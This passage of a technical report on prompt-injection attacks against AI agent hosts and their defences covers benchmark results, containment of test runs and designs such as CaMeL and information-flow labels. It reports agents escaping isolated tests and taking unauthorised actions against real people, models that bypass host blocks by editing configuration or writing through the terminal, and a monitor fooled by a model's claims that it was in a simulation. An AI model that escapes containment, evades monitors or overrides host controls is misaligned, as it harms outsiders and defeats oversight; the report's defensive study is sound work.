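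The evaluator has to try each way out from inside the test machine, including direct connections, name lookups, containers and every tool the agent can use, and confirm that each attempt fails. A statement in the prompt doesn't block any of these routes. Anthropic lists such checks, along with live monitoring of the logs, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also says that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have helped.

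Even one approved connection out of a test environment can be a weakness. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an isolated test had reached the internet and then Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account, the models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service for downloading software packages (summarised in Siddik, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, 2026). An evaluator who gives a host a relay to an outside model provider should treat that relay as another surface to attack. Running the model on local hardware removes the need for the relay.

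The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI named this access as one of five possible contributing factors, along with disabled safeguards and the lack of an explicit list of forbidden actions. The attempts failed and AISI knows of no real harm, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026).

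AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and no automatic control stopped it during those three days.

Companies have since set firmer limits. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI now pauses activity automatically if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic's system blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking first is better for a test of token theft, because an attacker can extract a token in a single request, long before 30 minutes have passed.

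The stop should depend on events in the system, for the same reason the oracle does. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards and found that these would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation persuaded them too.

For the Nextcloud test, reasonable stop conditions would be:

- a connection attempt to any address except the chat server, the model and the receiving server;
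- a message to any account that doesn't belong to the test;
- the appearance of a real credential anywhere in the test;
- a run that exceeds its time limit.

When one of these occurs, a control outside the virtual machine should cut the network, freeze the machine and keep the records. Unless the cause was an ordinary timeout, the evaluator should record the run separately, because the containment ended it before the host's own defences could succeed or fail.

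Closing the network makes a test less realistic, since an agent that can't reach anything may give up early. The evaluator can reduce this problem with a local name server that directs every lookup to the evaluator's own machines, so that requests appear to work. Link previews can also stay inside the closed network if the evaluator runs both the chat server and the program that fetches the previews. A commercial service such as Slack fetches previews from its own computers, so testing that path requires a receiving server on the public internet. In that case, the accounts, the workspace and every value in the messages should be dummies.

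Siddik's containment protocol also requires evaluators to restrict credentials and tools to a recorded list of permitted targets. It requires a plan for escapes, agreed in advance with any outside supplier, that covers pausing the test, preserving evidence and notifying those affected. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and was still trying to reach one of those organisations when it published its report.

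## What have tests of agent hosts found, and how far can the results be trusted?

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues published tests of 16 attacks on four agent hosts. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, 11 against NemoClaw, and seven each against IronClaw and Nanobot. The hosts ran mostly on default settings, and the attacker was either a chat peer the host had already accepted or the author of an installed skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of up to three trials.

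### Sixteen attacks on four hosts

Eleven attacks came from a chat peer and five from a skill. All four hosts used the same open model, a 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. The table shows the number of successful attacks, grouped by the protection that should have stopped them.

| Protection under attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
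| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandbox around code, settings and credentials | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on outgoing messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All successful attacks | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Failed attacks | | 0 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Attacks that did not apply | | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the 12 attacks that applied to IronClaw succeeded, as did 7 of the 15 that applied to Nanobot. The other attacks were excluded, usually because the host lacked a feature they needed. The four excluded for IronClaw all relied on a skill, which left only one skill attack, and it failed. IronClaw has fewer features that a hostile skill could exploit, but one failed attack is little evidence of how well it would withstand such a skill.

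The sandbox accounts for much of the difference between the hosts. Nanobot stopped all five attacks in that row, including attempts to rewrite the host's code and to read a secret from the user's home folder. OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, stopped none. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, because it works only on Linux, but Pirch and colleagues switched it on, as the project's documentation recommends. A user who left it off would have a weaker host than the one tested.

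A sandbox can block most attacks and still let one through. IronClaw and NemoClaw each stopped four of the five attacks, but IronClaw let the agent change its own configuration, and NemoClaw let the attacker extract the system prompt.

Two attacks worked on all four hosts. In one, a user told the agent a secret, and a different user asked for it and got it. In the other, the attacker had the agent message an account outside the conversation, even though the hosts are designed mainly to reply to people.

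Some of these successful attacks are clearer evidence of a security failure than others. OpenClaw already warns in its documentation that people who share a gateway share access, so stealing another user's secret there doesn't break a documented guarantee. In the web test, the agent visited an address on request, which is what a web tool is for, so the test succeeded because a restriction was missing, not because one failed. OpenClaw's security audit failed more clearly, because it checked for a dangerous function call but recognised only one way of writing it.

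The study tested OpenClaw 2026.4.15, which predates the fixes for both Claw Chain and the WhatsApp chain, so the table doesn't rank the hosts' current releases.

### The case for leaving chains out

Pirch and colleagues left complex attack chains out of their study. They consider trying every combination infeasible, and they argue that developers should stop the most direct attacks first, which would also reduce the number of workable chains. Their argument fits the graph model and is hard to dispute for OpenClaw as tested, because a peer who can get a secret file by asking for it doesn't need a chain.

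Some of the 16 attacks are short chains. The credential test, for example, starts with a chat message, goes through the file system and ends with the secret in the chat. But the study did not combine the weaknesses it tested separately.

Those combinations matter most on hosts that stop some of the direct attacks. Pirch and colleagues restored a clean snapshot before every run, which also discarded whatever the previous attack had gained. On IronClaw, the attempt to steal a credential failed, but the attempt to make the agent disable security measures in its own configuration succeeded. An attacker might change the configuration first and then retry the theft. This chain is an inference, and the setting that the agent changed may have nothing to do with protecting credentials.

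Another chain may be possible on NemoClaw, which blocked requests to arbitrary web addresses but not messages to outsiders, and let one skill read data that another had stored. The publisher of a hostile skill can't read the user's chat, so they might have the skill collect another skill's data and get the agent to message it to an account they control. This is also an inference, because the messaging test started from a chat peer and the study didn't combine the two attacks. NemoClaw withstood both attempts to read stored secrets, so the chain would probably yield private data but no keys.

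It makes sense to start with direct attacks, but stopping all 16 doesn't show that a host is secure, as Pirch and colleagues acknowledge. Chain tests would be most informative for a host that has reached that point.

*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, describes four chains that combine separate OpenClaw weaknesses. One leads from a hostile page or email through an approval bypass to the attacker's server. These chains come from classifying known flaws rather than from testing, and they can be harder to carry out than they appear. For example, *ASTELD* says the ClawJacked chain requires only that the victim visit a web page, but the attacker must also guess the gateway's password.

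### From 0% to 100% with the same model

Wang's canary tests used a program of about 600 lines with simulated tools, so they are evidence about models in a simple agent, not about a complete host. The five models had to summarise material and send the result to a supervisor, while hostile text contained an instruction to send a second report to an attacker's address. The text arrived by six routes: web pages, stored memory, tool results, ordinary PDFs, PDFs with invisible text, and audio.

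The table shows successful attacks out of all attempts in the main text-based tests, without any added defence.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat v3 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text already in memory | 12/12 | 0/24 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Web page summarised by one agent for another | 8/8 | 8/8 | 3/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Hostile text in a tool result | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
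| Text asking the agent to gain higher rights first | 0/28 | 1/28 | 1/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |

In these tests, attacks on DeepSeek always succeeded through tool results and never through memory, so an evaluator who tested only one of these routes would have missed the difference. Wang suggests that DeepSeek treats stored records as less trustworthy than live tool results, but this is a guess based on the model's behaviour.

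DeepSeek's overall success rate of 25% mostly reflects how many times each test ran. Weighting each row of the table equally would give about 51%. Neither figure predicts what would happen on a particular host, because that depends on where the host takes in untrusted text.

The number of runs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Wang set the models' temperature, which controls how much their output varies, to zero, so 24 runs with the same text are closer to one observation repeated 24 times than to 24 independent attempts. The DeepSeek result held across batches up to 17 days apart, so it is stable for this wording, but another wording might have worked.

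In the two-agent test, the first agent summarised a hostile page in a note for the second. The stage records show that attacks on both Claude models stopped at this step, because the models left the hostile text out of the note in all 40 runs, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek copied it every time. Wang concludes that a model that reliably keeps hostile text out of its notes can protect every agent that later reads them.

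Wang also suggests that Claude filters hostile text when it writes but not when it reads. In the test behind this claim, Claude Haiku read a note by GPT-4o-mini and carried out the hostile instruction in two of three runs. But the Claude models in the first row of the table only had to read the hostile record, and they resisted it in all 40 runs, so reading alone can't explain the two failures.

Wang then tried three defences, alone and together: a filter on what the agent writes to memory, a second model that checks outgoing queries, and markers around untrusted documents. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, every attack in the second and third rows of the table still succeeded. Wang attributes this to the defences checking the wrong places. The query checker, for example, inspected the agent's queries, but the hostile text arrived in the results.

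That explanation fits the memory filter less well. In the two-agent test, the agent itself wrote the hostile text to memory, so the filter should have had a chance to stop it. In the PDF tests, the same filter stopped the attack in all 12 runs. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Attacks spread over several sessions

Azarafrooz's CSTM-Bench tests whether a detector can recognise an attack whose parts arrive in different sessions. It contains 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios. An attack has about four hostile fragments on average, scattered among ordinary work. In some attacks each session builds on the last, while in others the pieces look unrelated until someone puts them together. One variant targets the detector with lines that look harmless in separate sessions but form an instruction to the detector when it reads the combined log.

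Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first judged each session separately, the second read the whole log at once, and the third read up to 50 messages, chosen mainly because they were unusual.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, then rewrote the sessions the first detector had flagged. It kept details such as web addresses, file names and tools but made the requests sound like authorised work. It revised each session up to six times to get it past the detector.

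| What the detector read | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Rewritten attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| The whole log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The detector that judged each session alone had a perfect score, but it also raised an alarm in 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. After the rewriting, it flagged no sessions in 12 of the attacks. The whole-log detector still caught five of those 12, including one that collected credentials step by step, but it missed six attacks that the session detector caught.

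Azarafrooz thinks the whole-log detector missed signs of an attack because the logs contained so much harmless material. The logs weren't too long for the model, since even the longest filled only about 15% of what it can read at once.

The third detector did best against the rewritten attacks, but the comparison favours it because the rewriting targeted the session detector. An attacker who knew how the third detector selected messages could try to make every message look ordinary. The sample is also small, with a 95% range of about 54% to 86% for 19 of 26 and about 32% to 68% for 13 of 26. Azarafrooz advises readers to treat all the numbers as directional.

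A language model wrote the sessions from prepared plans, and no host carried out the attacks. "Caught" means the detector recognised an attack in the log. The whole-log detector produces a result only after the last session, when a real attacker might already have the token.

### Tests that carry an attack into a second session

Two benchmarks from October 2026 follow an attack on a working host from one stage to a later one. *ZoneClaw* (2026) runs OpenClaw's gateway in an isolated environment with local mail, chat and web services. In each trial, the attacker plants something during one task and tries to use it during a second. Between the two, the test program keeps only the agent's stored files and starts a new OpenClaw process with no conversation history, so the first task can influence the second only through those files.

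One scenario sends data out through hidden copies of emails, and another mirrors a chat. Checks outside the agent's control inspect the services' logs, the agent's replies and its files. Such a trial tests planting, persistence and egress together, but it concentrates on the agent's memory and doesn't cover routes such as a stolen gateway token.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026) generates attacks automatically and scores planting instructions separately from triggering them. Attacks that exploited ambiguous parts of an interface were good at planting instructions on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw but much less effective at triggering them. Attacks that spread through memory were poor at planting instructions but became highly effective once the agent relied on the altered memory. Discarding every method with a low planting rate would therefore have excluded one of the most dangerous methods at the triggering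 stage.

*AutoRedClaw* found that OpenClaw and Nanobot were vulnerable to a wide range of harms, while the hosts designed for security had marked weaknesses against specific risks. The May results for OpenClaw and the more restricted hosts were similar, although the attacks were different.

### Do stronger models change the picture?

Pirch and colleagues repeated their attacks on two hosts with other models. These are the numbers of successful attacks:

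| Model | OpenClaw (16 attacks) | IronClaw (12 applicable attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That is fair for IronClaw but understates the change on OpenClaw, where GPT-5.5 stopped 11 attacks that had worked with Qwen. However, to save money, they did not adapt their prompts to the new models on OpenClaw. The five attacks that succeeded did so with unchanged prompts, and a persistent attacker might have managed more.

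With GPT-5.5, slightly more attacks worked on IronClaw, the host built for security, than on OpenClaw. The model sent an unauthorised message on IronClaw but not on OpenClaw. The host's standing instructions and the attacker's wording can both affect what a model does, so its refusal rate on one host is a poor guide to its refusal rate on another.

A model can also refuse late in the chain. On IronClaw, GPT-5.5 looked up another user's secret at the attacker's request but redacted part of it in the reply. The host had already allowed the access, so only the redaction kept the attacker from seeing the whole secret. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused the same request at first but complied after a simple prompt injection.

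*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found an even wider gap between models when it tested injections in documents that models use to write compliance paperwork. The attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% with GPT-4o and 10.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. Qwen2.5-7B is also the model from the silent egress experiment.

Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average, but this rate also varied by kind of attack. Four kinds, including data theft, succeeded in 5% of cases or fewer, so at least one other kind must have succeeded much more often.

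The age of the attacks matters as well as the age of the model. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a recent model on a selection of older published injection cases, and none succeeded. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded when the agent had no added defence, so the result on the old cases was a poor guide to the new ones. The new cases may be harder, or developers may have trained the model to resist attacks like the old ones.

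Stronger models seem to make many attacks fail, sometimes most of them. But some attacks still succeed, so using a stronger model doesn't replace limits on what the agent can reach.

### What a success rate can hide

A success rate of zero can mean that the attack never started. In Wang's PDF tests, GPT-5-mini sent nothing to the attacker, but the stage record showed that it had not opened the PDF in any of its 18 runs, so Wang left it out of the rest of the PDF analysis. The final result alone would have made GPT-5-mini look as safe as Claude.

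Baek and colleagues also found that studies use "success" to mean anything from producing forbidden text to choosing a malicious tool or changing an outside system. They recommend distinguishing three levels: a changed response from the model, a changed plan or action by the agent, and a verifiable unauthorised change in the system. A test of credential theft needs evidence of the third level.

A success rate can depend on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, a language model judged 19.6% of the attacks successful, while a rule-based check of the same runs counted 15.4%. The rate varied more by task, reaching 51.6% on technical writing. Tasks related to security were not reliably safer than others.

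Tests on old models can make the danger look greater than it is today. *LongPIBench* (August 2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, unless otherwise stated. In its test on reviewing papers, nearly every type of attack succeeded every time. Such a model takes little compute to run and is useful for comparing attacks, but its attack success rates shouldn't be applied to a host that uses a recent commercial model.

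Tests that use old attacks can make a host look safer than it is. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) warn that security benchmarks go out of date as developers patch software and train models on public test cases. Researchers used some intrusion-detection data from the early 1990s for over a decade, although it was obsolete within two years. Abdelnabi and colleagues write mainly about agents that do security work, but public attacks on hosts have the same problem, because a developer can block the exact attacks in a published test and leave close variants open.

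A detector can score much higher on scenarios it was trained on than on new ones. One of Wang's detectors looked for signs that a run had drifted from its original task. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, it scored 0.85 when its training data included the test scenarios and between 0.39 and 0.57 when it did not.

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose updating benchmarks like a consumer price index, which follows changes in what people buy. They would keep a fixed set of tests for comparisons over time and add new tests to cover new flaws. They also ask evaluators to report the worst result and the variation between runs, because an average can hide a rare but serious failure.

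The results are also limited because the tests used default settings. Pirch and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a host should be secure without expert configuration, and many new users will have the default settings. But a company that gives each team its own gateway and filters outgoing traffic runs a different system, as does an owner who has connected extra accounts and relaxed the sender rules. For both, the four-host study is more useful as a list of attacks to repeat on their own installation than as an estimate of their risk.

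## Which defences stop a chain, and at what cost?

A defence stops a chain by removing something the next link needs. Some defences work only if the model detects the attack. Others limit what the host will do even after an attacker has manipulated the model. This second kind usually takes longer to set up, slows the agent's answers more or prevents it from doing more tasks.

### Fixed identifiers and recorded origins

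An operator can keep impostors out by listing permitted senders only by their permanent account IDs. Numeric IDs are harder to look up and to recognise in a list, but this is a minor inconvenience. The check only covers who sent a message, so it doesn't stop a permitted colleague with bad intentions or a hostile page that the owner asks the agent to read.

Suwansathit and colleagues propose extending the origin record that OpenClaw now keeps for messages between sessions. Every piece of text in the context, including skill files, tool results and channel names, would carry a tag showing where it came from. The host could then allow or refuse a tool call based on who requested it.

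A tool call doesn't identify the sentence that prompted it, so the host can't easily tell who asked for it. The host can show the model the tags and rely on it to treat the right passages as untrusted, which is simple. Or it can assume that every passage influenced the call, which is safer but blocks more ordinary work.

### What each layer stopped in 900 attacks

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) counted attacks that the model refused separately from those that the host blocked. The attacks used A2A, a protocol that lets one agent send another a task. The attacker had a valid login for delivering tasks but no direct access to the machine.

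The attacker's message gets the agent to install a program that keeps running. The attacker then sends commands to that program and receives files from it directly, without going through the agent or the model.

Han tested three versions of this attack on three hosts (Hermes, OpenClaw 2026.9.2 and Claude Code), each with five commercial Chinese models, and ran every combination 20 times, for a total of 900 runs. A relay between host and model recorded each exchange, so neither the agent nor the attacker could alter the evidence. An AI judge classified every run twice, and people classified the 94 runs where its verdicts differed or were inconclusive.

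| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the harmful part, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the host blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attacker obtained the decoy data | 243 | 27.0% |

The model complied fully in 325 runs, and the host stopped only about a quarter of those. In the recordings, the model often tried to get the same result another way after a block, which may explain the low rate. When Hermes's file tool blocked a write to a protected location, the model wrote there through the terminal. When OpenClaw's list of permitted commands stopped it, the model edited the configuration file.

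The attack succeeded in 12% of runs on Hermes, 24% on OpenClaw and 45% on Claude Code. Models refused less often on OpenClaw (35%) than on Claude Code (46%), so OpenClaw's lower success rate came from attacks that failed after the model began to comply. Claude Code has no A2A server of its own, and its rate was measured through a connection added for the test.

Hermes did best largely because of a label. It puts a warning before each A2A message that the sender is untrusted, and tells the model not to follow embedded instructions or disclose secrets. OpenClaw's label only describes where the message came from. Han then changed the labels on Hermes, with 20 runs for each condition:

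| Where the hostile text was | Attack success without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| A message from another agent | 60% | 0% |
| A malicious tool already installed | 95% | 0% |
| Memory left by an earlier successful attack | 35% | 0% |

These effects are large for a line of text, but they probably overstate how well the labels work. Even with no successful attacks in 20 runs, the true success rate could be as high as 14%. Han chose the attack and model for which the hosts had differed most. In the first row, the replacement label described the message as routine, so the test compared a warning with a reassurance. In the silent egress experiment, tags around web content didn't stop any attacks, although that model was much smaller.

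All the runs were attacks, so they don't show how often a warning on every tool would make an agent refuse a legitimate tool. The attacks also followed fixed procedures, whereas a real attacker could respond to a refusal. But any valid login could deliver any task. A host that gave different logins different rights would have stopped some attackers earlier.

Han argues that the target can defend itself only when it decides whether to install the program. That is true of the hosts as tested, but after installation a sandbox could still hide the files from the program, and a firewall could stop it from contacting the attacker.

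### Filters and attackers who adapt

A filter looks for hostile text and removes or flags it before the model reads it. *PromptArmor* (2025), a paper on a filter with the same name as the security company cited earlier, reports an attack success rate of 0.00% with GPT-4.1, compared with about 55% without a defence. These results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as paying bills while reading planted text. But the planted text is fixed, so a filter can do well by recognising its style.

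*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker revise its attempts. A language model receives a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why some failed, and writes a new one. The program tries it on the agent and adds the result to the list. The attacker receives only each attempt's success rate, with no information about which defence is in use.

On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, did the same against the revised attacks. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the revised ones. Ma and colleagues add that researchers with full knowledge of the defences and much more computing power have achieved attack success rates above 90% against many published ones.

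Filters also interfere with ordinary work. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an injection detector cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed under attack from about 61% to 32%. A different defence, repeating the user's request, raised it from 61% to about 70%. Some of these tasks were impossible because the planted text had overwritten information the agent needed, such as the details of a bill. This lowers all three figures but doesn't explain the differences between them.

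A filter is still worth having if it takes few resources to run and makes an attacker work harder, but it isn't a reason for an owner to give the agent broader access.

### Credentials and rules outside the agent's reach

A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it. Somebody used Cline's stolen token six days after the company thought it had been revoked, and a token with a one-hour lifetime would have expired by then. Short lifetimes don't stop a thief who uses the token immediately, or one who still controls the host and can steal the replacement.

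A credential is safer if the agent never holds it. A separate program outside the sandbox can keep the credential and add it to permitted requests, so the agent can fetch mail without seeing the mail token. An attacker who steers the agent then has no token to copy. But the agent can still misuse the credential through that program, as a confused deputy, so the token also needs a narrow scope. For example, an agent that only reads a calendar doesn't need a token that can delete it. Setting this up takes the owner time, and some services offer only broad tokens.

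The agent should also be unable to change the rules about what needs approval. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that changes to these rules go through a separate, more trusted route than commands do. For example, an owner could store the rules under another system account and require a person at the machine to change them. Without such protection, the model in Han's OpenClaw runs got round a blocked command by editing the configuration.

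Approval also depends on the person who gives it. Pirch and colleagues warn that users tire of requests and tend to grant too much, as they do with phone apps, but they don't measure the effect. A host can ask less often by letting each skill declare its permissions in advance. A weather skill would then have no access to mail, so the user wouldn't have to refuse it at run time. IronClaw has only four such permissions, which are too coarse for many distinctions like this.

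When the host asks a person for approval, it should show the final action. In one of the Claw Chain flaws, the shell inserted secret values into a command after OpenClaw had approved its text, so even a careful person could have approved a harmless command and had a different one run.

### Sandboxes and one egress policy

A sandbox stops commands run inside it from reading the rest of the machine. Suwansathit and colleagues would also turn off its network access by default. A skill that can call even one helper program outside the sandbox can use that program to bypass it. Tools that need other files or the network stop working until the owner makes exceptions, and each exception weakens the protection a little.

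Tools inside the sandbox still share one context. Pirch and colleagues suggest running each skill in a fresh context that holds only the data it needs. A skill that summarises web pages would then have no access to a token that another tool had read. None of the four hosts they studied did this deliberately.

They recommend applying the same controls to outgoing data whether it leaves through web browsing, messages, email, shell commands or skill programs. A list of permitted domains isn't enough for messages, since an owner's friends and an attacker may use the same Telegram servers. The rule has to list the accounts the agent may contact.

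An attacker can still steal data through a service the agent is allowed to use. If the agent can upload files to a storage service, an attacker with an account there can try to make the agent share a file with that account. Restricting the agent to the owner's folders helps, but the agent may still publish a secret through another permitted action, such as commenting on a public page.

How much such a policy limits an agent depends on the agent's work. An agent that files invoices may need five destinations, while one that does research may need thousands. The owner of a research agent can split the work between two agents, one that browses the open web without access to private data and one that has the data but can't reach the open web, though any text the browsing agent passes on is still untrusted.

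A wrapper can impose an egress policy without changes to the host inside it, but the host's internal flaws remain. In the May tests of NemoClaw, for example, one user could still get another's secret. The policy allowed the reply because, from outside, it looked like an ordinary message to a permitted chat.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control interprets origin tags cautiously, assuming that everything in the context may have influenced the model. As *SPA* (2026) explains, it uses confidentiality labels to record who may receive a piece of data and integrity labels to record how far the data's source deserves trust.

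If the context contains items x₁ to xₙ, the host gives it the combined label

ℓ = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ),

where ⊔ keeps the most secret and least trusted parts of each. The host allows a call to tool t only if

ℓ ⊑ ℓ(t),

meaning that the context is no more secret and no less trusted than the tool accepts. Suppose the agent has read a private token and then a stranger's web page. The host blocks a web request to an outsider, because the context is secret, and a shell command, because the context is untrusted. It does so even if the model believes every word on the page.

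FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), takes this approach. In its basic form, a model's output inherits the labels of everything the model has read. The paper acknowledges that this is sound but may be too conservative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the usual result, in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. An agent may also have a good reason to follow outside documentation or release selected private information.

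Somebody then has to decide when to relax a label. Asking a person to approve exceptions brings back the problem of fatigue, although *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work that reduces the number of requests by considering labels during planning. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) avoids some restrictions by giving a helper agent its own label, so the helper loses its sensitive tools only after it reads untrusted data.

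*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) criticises FIDES for leaving enforcement to the model. That criticism is hard to reconcile with FIDES's published algorithm, in which program code combines the labels, and with *SPA*'s account of a check on each tool call. The alternative proposed in *Confuse the Model* is still useful. Code outside the agent's control tracks which private records the agent has read and checks them against the destination. The check doesn't depend on finding the original words in the message, so paraphrasing the data doesn't hide it.

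### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) never shows the planning model untrusted data. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal for two models, one that has tools and sees only trusted text, and one that reads untrusted text and has no tools.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Anna a summary of Monday's meeting notes. The planning model receives the request and the list of tools, and writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Anna. An interpreter runs the program and passes the notes to the reading model, which returns a summary. The interpreter stores the summary as a value that the planning model never receives.

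If the notes contain a hidden instruction to read a token file, it may mislead the reading model, but that model has no tool for opening the file. The program has no step that opens it either, and nothing in the notes can add one. The notes can at most influence which of the program's existing branches runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

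The attacker can still change the data. The notes might give a false address for Anna, and the program would send the summary there. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these tags before every tool call. A rule that the recipient must have permission to read the notes would stop the message. But somebody has to write that rule, and it wouldn't stop a false sentence inside the summary from reaching Anna.

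The design works well when the user specifies what to do. It works less well for requests such as "deal with whatever this email asks for", which are hard to plan in advance because the right steps depend on text the planning model isn't allowed to read. These requests also most need protection. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often on them, and point out that people often delegate such details.

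Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when several agents work together. In their test, one agent read job applications from a database, a coordinator summarised them, and a third sent the summary over Slack. Each ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. Text planted in the database passed through the first two agents as data, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, added a step to its program and emailed the data to the attacker. OpenClaw had a similar flaw when it stored messages between sessions as user turns.

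Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents separately. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% average would hardly have revealed a gap that an attacker could exploit on purpose. They ran the agents without any data rules, so the results measure the effect of separating plans from data, not of CaMeL as a whole.

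With the repair, agents completed fewer tasks, but the drop was modest for the strongest models, which cope better with the restrictions. Defences can also slow the agent down. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and prompt changes, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports substantial delays for information-flow methods generally. A few extra seconds matter more in a live conversation than in a nightly report.

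None of these designs controls a plugin's own code, which can read a file without asking a model.

### Meta's Rule of Two

An owner who can't rebuild the host can restrict each session instead. Meta's "Rule of Two" (2025) lets an agent have at most two of three capabilities in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing state or communicating externally. A task that needs all three requires human supervision or some other reliable check.

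The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers actions that send nothing out, such as deleting files. It is easy to implement but prevents agents from doing a lot of work unsupervised. An assistant that reads incoming mail, checks the owner's calendar and replies needs all three capabilities, and such tasks are a large part of what people want from an assistant.

Two capabilities can also be enough to do harm. An agent with no private data could still follow instructions on a hostile page and post spam from its owner's account. The rule counts capabilities within a session, but an agent's memory can carry a stranger's text into the next session. A session that reads no web pages may look free of untrusted input even though the agent's notes contain some. The owner would have to count such notes as untrusted, which is difficult if the host doesn't record where they came from.

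### One policy point or many fixes?

Fixing flaws one at a time is quick, and owners need the patches whatever else they do. But each fix covers only the reported route. Enforcing policy at a single point covers every route, though a mistake there can leave all of them open.

Some invented numbers help to show where each approach is better. Suppose a host has 15 chat adapters, each with its own sender check, and each check has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one adapter is open is

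1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54.

With one shared check, the chance of a mistake is 0.05, although a mistake would open all 15 adapters. An attacker needs only one way in, so the shared check is much safer than separate checks.

Defences on successive links protect less when they share a cause of failure, as the two safeguards discussed earlier did. If a sender check, a sandbox and an egress filter each fail independently with probability 0.1, an attacker gets past all three with probability 0.001. If one component with the same failure rate makes all three decisions, that probability rises to 0.1.

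It therefore makes sense to use one shared check for alternative routes to the same result and separate checks for successive links in a chain. The single policy check that Suwansathit and colleagues propose is consistent with this approach if the sandbox and the firewall stay independent of it.

Its location matters as well. Most requests already pass through the gateway, but it also has the most advisories, and Suwansathit and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes it over can reach every component it connects. A small separate program with few other duties would be easier to audit. Pirch and colleagues also argue for keeping privileged code small, but add that moving code elsewhere helps only if the moved code loses some of its privileges.

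### One chain under three budgets

An attacker has two ways into the invented host from earlier, a chat message and a hostile skill. With the same figures, at least one of them works with probability 0.65. The attacker might also want the owner's mail, which the agent and its skills can always read because the agent needs it for its work.

The effects of the defences below are invented too, and each row keeps the defences from the row above.

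| Budget | Link to cut next | Token stolen | Mail stolen | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.47 | 0.59 | Both ways in and every exit |
| One evening | Reading the token (0.8 falls to 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.59 | The mail, and anything else the agent may read |
| One week | Sending data out (0.9 falls to 0.2) | 0.01 | 0.13 | Permitted services and accounts |
| Several months | Steering the model (0.5 falls to 0.05) | 0.007 | 0.07 | Skill programs, and requests that let outside text choose the action |

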